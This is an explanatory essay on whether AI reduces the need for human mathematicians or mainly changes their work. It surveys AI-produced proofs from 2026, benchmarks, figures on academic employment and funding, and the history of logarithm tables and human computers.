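# Does AI reduce the need for human mathematicians, or mainly change their work?

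## What do mathematicians do, and what would it mean not to need them?

Mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and abstract structures by strict reasoning, and research mathematicians try to answer questions about them that nobody has answered before. For most of history only people could do this. In 2026 AI systems began to solve long-standing open problems, sometimes with very little human help, and by that autumn mathematicians were arguing in public about whether their profession had a future. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) includes the warning "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years." Others expect the profession to continue but work differently. The debate is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because proving theorems is only one part of a mathematician's job and partly because people use "need" in more than one sense.

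### Conjectures, proofs and programs that check them

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe true but have not yet proved. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest number grows only slightly faster than n. By May 2026 an AI system had proved him wrong. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) called this the first result from an AI working autonomously that was exciting in itself, and suggested that people may have missed the disproof because they had settled on the belief that Erdős was right.

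A proof establishes a statement through steps that each follow from what is already accepted. For example, every odd number has the form 2a + 1, so the sum of two odd numbers, 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This argument covers every pair of odd numbers, which testing pairs one by one could not do.

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then writes answers, computer code and proofs. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, often alongside other agents. For example, one agent might write a program to test small cases of a conjecture while another drafts a proof and a third checks the draft for mistakes.

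Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols, and a reader has to judge each step. A formal proof uses a computer language so exact that a program can check every step. Lean is the most used language and checking program. In Lean, the proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, because the program computes both sides and gets the same result. Formalization, which means translating an ordinary proof or statement into such a language, usually takes far more than one word. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, he posted four pages on his own website, along with a formal proof of 17 million lines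 of Lean.

### The tasks of a research mathematician

Finding proofs gets most of the attention and prizes, but mathematicians also choose questions, form conjectures and definitions, check and explain proofs, build theories, referee papers, supervise doctoral students, and teach.

The tasks that come before a proof can matter more than the proof. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, treat proving a conjecture as one of several "intellectual moves" mathematicians can make, along with abstracting a concept, framing a question or a definition, generalizing a result and constructing an example. One of their cases is a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which was important because of the questions in it. Work on those questions has since filled thousands of pages and earned several Fields Medals, the best-known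 prize in mathematics.

Theory-building is slower. In the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai found a consistent geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. Accepting that result was a smaller job for mathematicians than rethinking what the word "geometry" covers, which led to whole new subjects.

People weigh these tasks differently. The same contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* is a self-described problem-solver but notes that many colleagues work on long programs to develop an area rather than on single problems. Still, the profession has tended to rank its members by the problems they solve. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, complains that success at one task, the final step of a famous open problem, has decided whose opinion counts on what is worth studying.

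Refereeing means reading a paper that a colleague has submitted to a journal and advising the editors whether to publish it. The referee checks for errors and judges the paper's worth, and a paper can easily pass one test but not the other. In late September 2026 a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda (they do not identify which) for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. He had no particular doubts about its correctness, but it bothered him that he could no longer tell whether anyone had investigated anything. He had always taken a paper as its author's declaration that an investigation deserved other people's attention.

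The remaining tasks involve other people directly. A supervisor guides a doctoral student through several years of study and a first piece of original research. A professor also plans courses, marks examinations, advises students, applies for grants and sits on committees. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postsecondary Teachers*, teaching and working with students may take up most of a professor's time in small colleges.

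### Who pays for the time

Hardly anyone is paid only to prove theorems, and job titles are a poor guide to how many people do mathematical research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists only about 2,400 U.S. jobs with the title "mathematician" in 2024, half of them with the federal government. Professors are counted separately, as college teachers of mathematical sciences, who held 57,100 jobs in 2025. That figure overstates the number of researchers. According to O*NET OnLine's *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary*, the category includes both people who mainly teach and people who teach and do research.

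A survey of people with doctorates gives a closer estimate. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*, 19,900 people with doctorates in mathematics or statistics worked in American four-year colleges and universities in 2023. Research was the main activity of 6,450 of them, more than half of whom gave teaching as their second activity. Adding those who put research second brings the total to about 12,350. That is probably the best available estimate of how many university researchers the country has in these subjects, though it runs low because the survey leaves out people who earned their doctorates abroad.

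The Center's companion table, *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, lists 38,500 holders of such doctorates across all employers in 2023, of whom 13,000 mainly did research and development. So about half of those 13,000 worked outside four-year universities, in companies or government for example. Only 5,050 of them mainly did basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in view. Alpöge's employer, which sells AI, is a recent and rather unusual case of a company paying for a famous piece of pure mathematics.

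Universities pay mathematicians largely to teach. Tuition and state budgets cover professors' salaries during term, and most doctoral students in mathematics live mainly on pay for assisting with courses. But universities choose mathematicians largely by their research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists research first among the grounds for tenure, which protects professors from dismissal without just cause. If AI made research records less valuable, universities would still need people to teach, but departments would have lost their usual way of choosing them.

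Grants in mathematics are small compared with those in other sciences. American universities spent about $1.17 billion on research in mathematics and statistics in the 2024 fiscal year, less than a sixth of what they spent on the physical sciences, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures*. Federal agencies committed $40.5 billion to university research that year, including $515 million for mathematics and statistics, according to the Center's *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*. Mathematicians seldom need laboratories, so grants go mostly to conferences, workshops and other ways of bringing people together in person, as Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* explained when it reported a 72 percent reduction in federal funding. Such cuts probably affect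 meetings and travel well before they eliminate professors' posts.

Private donors also fund research time. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics* program pays to extend a professor's research leave from one term to a full year, free of teaching and administration. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) note that endowments given specifically for academic mathematics support a "noticeable share" of positions, and that universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else. They don't quantify the share, and they write from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is much richer than most employers of mathematicians.

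The number of permanent posts depends on these budgets and on retirements, and much less on how many able people want one. Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026) model American careers this way in *A Discrete—Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*. Each year's vacancies equal the number of faculty multiplied by the share who leave, and hires cannot exceed vacancies. For example, if there are 20,000 faculty and 3 percent leave in a year, 600 posts open, whether 700 people apply or 1,400. Applicants who are not hired accumulate in postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate. Babasola and colleagues did not fit the model to hiring records, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. It is consistent with what was happening before AI could prove much. Bressoud, in *Selected Data from the 2021 CBMS Survey, Part I*, reported that the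 number of full-time mathematics faculty in American four-year institutions grew between 2015 and 2021, but almost entirely outside the tenured and tenure-eligible ranks.

### Three senses of "need"

Someone who asks whether the world still needs mathematicians may be asking about results, about wages or about meaning.

In the technical sense, the question is whether some results would be lost without people. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, a conversation between two mathematicians, assume the most extreme answer, that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. They call this the Solved Axiom. Neither thinks it describes AI today, but they grant it to see how much would follow. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, goes some way towards it, writing that AI systems are now better than the best human mathematicians at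 proving and validating results. But these are two tasks out of nine, and someone could accept Runge's claim and still think that people choose better questions. Koberda sees this gap and proposes extending the axiom so that AI also explains its results better than any person and picks the next directions of research.

In the economic sense, mathematicians are needed if people would pay for their work. Koberda and Kontorovich argue that even if AI could solve everything, students would want to learn from human experts and universities would hire them to teach. Conversely, work that only people can do may not earn them a living. *Navigating the AI crisis* compares mathematics to dancing, which people could not hand over entirely to machines, but says a world where almost nobody can pursue mathematics as a profession is quite possible.

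Another question is whether mathematics has any point if nobody understands it. Kontorovich thinks a giant store of correct proofs that no human understands would be worthless. Koberda notes that someone could still defend it as raw material for an AI that develops useful technology.

These senses give different answers for the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Nobody had to read 17 million lines to be sure of the steps. In the technical sense, people were not needed for that task, except to confirm that the statement in Lean meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear whether they were needed to find the proof, since Alpöge worked on it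 with Claude. Hadari and Koberda observe that certification gave mathematicians grounds for accepting the theorem, but that they still had to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead. If the purpose of mathematics is that people understand it, people are still needed, because at least some of them have to do that understanding.

In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) turns this into a general defence of the profession, arguing that after a machine settles a famous conjecture, someone must still see why it is true, judge whether it matters and fit it into a structure that others can use. The argument is right about the work that remains but weaker on who will do it, since an AI might write the best explanation as well. It also leaves open who would pay people to spend months on a theorem that everyone already accepts.

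### The two claims

The first claim is that AI reduces the need for mathematicians. Koberda and Kontorovich call its strongest form the Doom Premise, which they state in order to attack it. Under this premise, if the Solved Axiom holds, there is no longer any demand for professional research mathematicians or for human mathematical expertise. Koberda himself says that even a weaker version, such as a dramatic fall in federal funding, could do severe damage. The testable form of the claim is that institutions will pay fewer people to do mathematical research than they would have without AI, because AI takes over tasks such as finding and checking proofs.

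The second claim is that AI mainly changes the work. Etingof and Gerovitch expect the profession to turn away from an "ownership culture", in which priority and publication records decide careers, and towards deep understanding, judgement, communication and the care of a shared body of knowledge. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that mathematicians may spend less time carrying out procedures and more time deciding which problems deserve attention and how the pieces fit together. Both changes could happen in a smaller profession, so the second claim competes with the first only if it specifies how many mathematicians will be employed. Whether that number proves right depends on displacement, the loss of human work when a machine takes over a task, and on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity of mathematics wanted rises when its cost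 falls by one percent. The second claim is therefore that institutions will pay about as many people to do mathematical research as they would have without AI, or more, while those people's hours move from finding proofs to choosing questions, checking results and explaining them.

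## How much mathematical research can AI now do without people?

How far AI can replace mathematicians depends first on which parts of a research project it can complete alone. Even when AI solves a problem, people may have chosen it, steered the system or checked the proof. In the main cases of 2026, people's involvement ranged from writing a single query to spending four days directing thousands of agents.

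### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this problem, one of thousands Erdős left, as "both simple to explain and mathematically deep." According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI's staff were testing a general-purpose model, not specially trained for mathematics, on a whole collection of Erdős problems, not just this one. The model produced the proof in response to an ordinary chatbot query. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls it the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably have published if people had done the work alone.

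The exact conjecture is that for any fixed exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs at distance one among n points stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The model found arrangements of points that exceed this limit for some fixed exponent above 1. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then showed that, for some arbitrarily large values of n, n points can form more than n^1.014 such pairs. The extra factor, n^0.014, grows without limit but slowly, and is only about 25 when n is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

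A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America thinks the model worked with ideas that mathematicians had already written about. In the columnist's view, its contribution was to start from the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. If that is right, people already had the techniques. But spending months on an attempt that most experts expect to fail can hurt a mathematician's career, a risk that a model doesn't face.

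Experts read the proof before the announcement, and OpenAI published their comments with it. On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete formal proof that he had steered ChatGPT to write. People chose the list of problems and judged the answer, and the model found the proof.

OpenAI's next set of results, which appeared around 1 August, covered ten open problems in fields such as group theory and lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the words or parts of words that AI companies charge for. Staff and the model then prepared the manuscripts together, and the model afterwards wrote a formal proof of each argument. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had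 tried and failed to solve.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to even out the motion, so a breakdown would have to overcome it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official statement has four versions. In A and B the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down.

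On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, shrinking and speeding up without limit while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth. Otherwise the breakdown would come from an infinite force imposed from outside.

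*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff reached their result. On 1 September they heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, its test scores were far above those of earlier models, and they decided to try it on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. They divided the agents into groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups worked on versions A or B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others on C or D.

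One of the supposedly easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a smooth flow under these equations can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised the staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, the staff also switched to a further trained version of the model. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass each group's most useful ideas to the others. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. A released model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to produce and verify a formal proof.

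The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes work, and The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* put the likely cost in the millions of dollars. They wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, so more than half went to other problems.

OpenAI says that its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the ideas that the staff passed around came from the agents. But the staff decided which problem looked promising, when to abandon the others and which partial results to share, as a good research supervisor does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* fairly describes the agents as both autonomous and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026)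 calls the solution a milestone and stresses that it came from mathematicians and AI models working together.

People outside OpenAI contributed too, though how much is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already shown that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method for the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. Even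 on OpenAI's account, though, the rumour was useful, because a team that hears that a ninety-year-old problem has been solved learns that it is within reach and has good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). People's main contribution was to write the list of problems.

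Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. They also report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and had proved special cases of another 27 percent. Most of the 372 results were general proofs and only 78 were counterexamples, which suggests that AI's success did not come mainly from searching for a single object that breaks a rule.

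One 199-page paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at the strip's edges. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8, which by symmetry clears an eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI said that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing. The result was the strongest of its kind for about six weeks, until Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the full hypothesis. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean community rushed to check that proof.

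The other example goes back to 1900, when David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The October release proves that no algorithm can do it for fractions either. Earlier attempts stalled on defining the whole numbers inside the fractions by a suitable formula, a step that the model's 62-page proof avoids.

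A computer could check many of the papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formalization blog, says that about 45 percent came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42 percent. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Another fourteen proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, seven specialists in formal proof, concluded from the release that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally."

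### The problems the model did not solve

The success rate was 372 out of about 4,000, or 9.3 percent. The withdrawal of three manuscripts hardly changes it. OpenAI regards about 234 of the problems as fully solved, which gives a rate of just under 6 percent.

The other 3,600 or so problems matter as much as the 372 the model solved, because a list of successes doesn't show how often the model succeeds. The 372 papers would look the same if the model had tried only 400 problems, and a mathematician with an open problem could then sensibly hand it over and wait. At the actual rate of about one in eleven, the model is worth trying, but she should expect to keep working on the problem herself. This is why Willison's complaint about the August results was serious, and why the number of attempts may be the most useful figure OpenAI published in October.

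Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each result took nearly eleven attempts' worth of computing, and the estimate rises from $100 to $1,000 per result to about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still much less than a professor's annual salary.

The rate also depends heavily on who draws up the list. Leech and colleagues compare the 9 percent rate with a 45 percent rate that OpenAI had announced earlier. Such a drop would be strange if the rate depended only on the model's strength, but not if the two lists differed in difficulty.

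A larger effort would presumably solve some of the 3,600 remaining problems, since the model mostly got one prompt and a few hours, whereas the Navier–Stokes group wrote 130 billion tokens. A later model may solve others with no extra effort. The rate measures what one model could do with limited effort in the autumn of 2026, not how much mathematics will remain for people. But the failures show that the model could not be relied on to solve any particular problem with that little effort, so someone still had to decide which problems deserved a second, larger attempt.

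### First Proof

Companies choose what to announce, so tests designed by outsiders are a useful check. In the First Proof project, leading mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have already answered. They have not published the proofs, so the proofs cannot be in a model's training text. These questions are closer to mathematicians' everyday work than famous conjectures are. A researcher writing a paper may need to prove dozens of smaller statements, and an AI that could reliably prove them would change the job even if it never solved a Millennium problem.

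The first batch, in February 2026, was an experiment in which the organisers posted ten problems, gave everyone a week and then released their own solutions. The rules disallowed mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the entries. OpenAI tried all ten problems, and its staff worked with feedback from experts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The organisers found some of the submitted answers nearly impossible to check, and they struggled to tell how much of an answer came from the AI and how much from the mathematicians guiding it.

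For the second batch, tested between March and June, they ran the models themselves and had human referees check every answer, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 and judged that this fell short of top mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right.

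The comparison with people is less fair than it sounds. The human score was bound to be ten out of ten, because each question's author had already solved it. Few mathematicians could have answered questions from ten different specialities, and perhaps none could have got six right. On the other hand, a question that a specialist has already answered is certain to have a proof of manageable length, while an open problem may not. The organisers also turned down offers to test the most advanced internal model, so the score covers only models that they could run themselves by June. OpenAI's results since August come from stronger models.

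### Epoch AI's open problems

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests AI models on math problems that nobody has solved. Mathematicians on an editorial board help sort the problems into tiers of importance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. The institute normally gives a model four attempts at each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt and access to web search and a programming tool. When a verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician has to confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the headline count. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers and lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

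The first AI solution on FrontierMath came in March. Will Brian had contributed a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson, which he had since tried several times to prove. He rated it "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after an AI solved it, he planned to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas. Brian posed the problem, judged its worth in advance and took on the explanation, while the AI did the part he had been unable to do. In late July David Turturean, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem about the 2-adic numbers in the "solid result" tier. On 16 September Epoch changed its policy on problems that people and AI solve together, revising what it means for AI to solve a problem.

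*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Adamczewski of Epoch and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, describes a stricter test that Epoch added in September. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August, based on interest and difficulty. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem to produce a formal proof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent). Including its failed attempts, each solution cost at most about $10,000, near the top of the range for the October results.

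These scores are low partly because of the choice of problems. By August AI had already solved a number of Erdős problems, so Bloom was choosing from those that remained. The budget matters even more. Four attempts of a million tokens each total four million, and the Navier–Stokes work used more than 30,000 times as many. Epoch's tests are therefore a good guide to what a mathematician with an ordinary subscription or a small grant can expect from AI, but not to what a company can achieve by putting its full resources into one question.

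### High-rank elliptic curves

An AI can also help break a record without coming much closer to answering the question behind it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at this point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions, and repeating the construction yields infinitely many. The rank of an elliptic curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its other fractional solutions, leaving aside at most a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1 because all its fractional solutions come from the first one in this way.

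Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve has a limit. In August 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, beating a record of 28 that had stood since 2006 (Diehl, *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*). Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* (2024) reported that the discovery renewed the debate about how these equations behave. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, but they used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) presented the race as a sign of those limits.

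Records of this kind are well suited to AI because the goal is a number, any proposed curve is easy to test, and more computing produces more candidates. But no single curve can settle whether ranks can grow without limit. That would require either constructing curves of higher and higher rank without end or proving that a ceiling exists. The unit distance conjecture was different, because one good construction was enough to refute it.

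### Which tasks AI does alone

The table shows the situation at the end of November 2026. "Alone" means that people supplied the problem and the computing power but did not guide the work.

| Research task | How AI takes part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proving or disproving a stated conjecture at low cost | Alone, but unreliably | The October release produced results on about 9 percent of 4,000 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the hard set that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. |
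| Proving the smaller statements that come up within a research project | Alone, with errors | The best model got 6 of 10 in the second First Proof batch, by Castelvecchi's count. Stronger models have appeared since. |
| Solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | With people | OpenAI's staff chose the target, moved agents to it and passed ideas between groups. |
| Turning a finished proof into a formal one | Alone in the largest cases | GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours over Navier–Stokes. |
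| Checking proofs written in prose | With people | First Proof relied on human referees. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. |
| Breaking a numerical record | With people | The elliptic curve searches used Elkies's technique. |
| Writing papers | With people | Staff prepared the August manuscripts with the model. For future releases OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations. |
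| Choosing which problems to attempt | Thin evidence | People drew up the list or picked the target in every case here. |
| Forming conjectures, definitions and theories | Thin evidence | First Proof and Epoch's tests set problems that people had already stated. |

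## What happened to human work when logarithm tables, calculators and computers arrived?

AI is the latest of several tools to take over work that mathematicians once did by hand. Logarithm tables, calculating machines and electronic computers took over arithmetic, which had filled much of an astronomer's working life and later became a paid occupation for human computers. Some mathematicians find this history reassuring. Dutykh (2026), in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, argues that when computers arrived, people moved up from doing arithmetic to designing the methods that machines would follow. That is a fair account of applied mathematics as a subject, but the effect on individuals depended on how much of their job was arithmetic.

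### How a logarithm table works

The logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 must be raised to in order to give that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2 because 10² = 100, and the logarithm of 3.47 is about 0.54033 because 10^0.54033 is about 3.47. Multiplying two powers of 10 means adding their exponents, as in 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. So anyone with a table of logarithms can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms and looking up which number has that sum as its logarithm.

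To multiply 3.47 by 62.9 with a logarithm table, the user first looks up 3.47 and finds 0.54033. Tables usually cover only the numbers from 1 to 10, so the user treats 62.9 as 10 × 6.29, finds 0.79865 for 6.29 and adds 1 for the factor of 10, which makes 1.79865. The two logarithms add up to 2.33898. The 2 before the decimal point means that the answer is in the hundreds, and the user searches the table for 0.33898. The nearest entries are 0.33846, for 2.18, and 0.34044, for 2.19. Since 0.33898 lies about 26 percent of the way from the first to the second, the number is about 2.1826 and the answer is about 218.26. The exact product is 218.263.

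A logarithm table hardly helps with short numbers. But multiplying two seven-digit numbers by hand takes 49 small multiplications and then adding seven rows, while a good table reduces the work to three look-ups and one addition. With a table, division becomes subtraction, and finding a square root means halving a logarithm.

John Napier, a Scottish landowner, published the idea of logarithms in 1614 after about twenty years of work, according to Roegel's *Napier's ideal construction of the logarithms* (2012). Henry Briggs, a professor of geometry in London, recalculated the tables in the more convenient base 10 and published his first set in 1617. The bookseller Kronecker Wallis notes that a single astronomical calculation might need dozens of multiplications of six- or seven-digit numbers, and that tables cut hours of this work to minutes. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace supposedly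 said that logarithms "doubled the life of the astronomer." They also helped navigators, who used formulas with many multiplications to work out a ship's position from the height of the sun or a star. According to *A Picture Should Be Worth a Million Numbers* (2014), logarithms also allowed people who were not "mathematical geniuses" to attempt complicated calculations.

Astronomers did not become redundant, because arithmetic was a chore within their job and not the point of it.

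### Making the tables

Someone had to calculate every entry in a logarithm table, and errors could creep in during calculation, copying or typesetting, according to the Whipple Museum in Cambridge. In the 1790s France's revolutionary government adopted decimal units, including a decimal division of the circle, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. It asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, to produce new ones on a larger scale than anyone had tried. He later wrote that he could not hope to live long enough to finish using earlier table-makers' methods. Then he came across a passage in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* about pin-makers who raise their output by splitting the work into small steps, and he decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

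In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 address, de Prony described his workforce. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight planners, practised at turning formulas into numbers, calculated the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining 99 lines and needed to know only how to add and subtract.

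Adding was enough to fill in the tables because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences increase by 2 each time. The next difference is therefore 7 + 2 = 9, and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25, with no multiplication needed. Logarithms don't follow such an exact pattern, but over a short stretch of a table a few columns of differences reproduce them closely enough. The planners supplied the starting numbers and differences, and everyone else filled in the columns below by adding.

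Each of de Prony's human computers did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and they did every calculation twice as a check. In less than two years they produced about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1 percent came directly from the formulas. De Prony may have exaggerated the size of his team, since surviving payrolls suggest no more than about 25 computers at a time. Even so, most of the jobs were in arithmetic and only a handful in mathematics.

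The tables were never printed in full, and *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) calls them a white elephant. Their lasting influence came from the way the work was organised. De Prony had noticed that the workers with the least understanding made the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their part and designed one, the Difference Engine. It never went into regular use, and people went on doing the additions for another century.

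Many human computers worked for observatories. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes the first day of Edwin Dunkin, who started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen. He sat down at eight in the morning to calculate positions of Mercury on printed forms and finished at eight in the evening. Dunkin eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society, but many of the teenagers hired at the lowest wages did not stay long.

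At the Harvard College Observatory, most human computers were women. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026), historians have identified 216 women who worked on its collection of 400,000 photographic plates. A few, such as Henrietta Leavitt, made important discoveries and had distinguished careers. Most never rose above the post of computer.

In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, which created jobs for unemployed Americans during the Great Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. By 1940 it had 450 staff and was the largest computing organisation in the world, according to NIST, the U.S. standards institute. David Alan Grier, a historian of computing, said in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) that some recruits did not understand negative numbers and most did not understand division, so the project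 had separate groups for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a tiny one for long division.

Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell and had been keeping books for a hat store. Grier writes in the Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that she led 12 mathematicians, who found suitable methods in libraries and turned them into worksheets. She learned that having several people repeat a calculation was not enough to catch errors, because people who use the same technique tend to make the same mistakes, so she used differences in reverse. If someone had written 17 for 16 in the list of squares, the differences would run 3, 5, 8, 8 and the differences of those would run 2, 3, 0 instead of 2, 2, 2, which shows where to look for the error.

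One member of the National Academy of Sciences thought the government should spend the money for the 450 computers on fellowships instead, and guessed that it would support up to 30 mathematics students.

### Calculating machines and electronic computers

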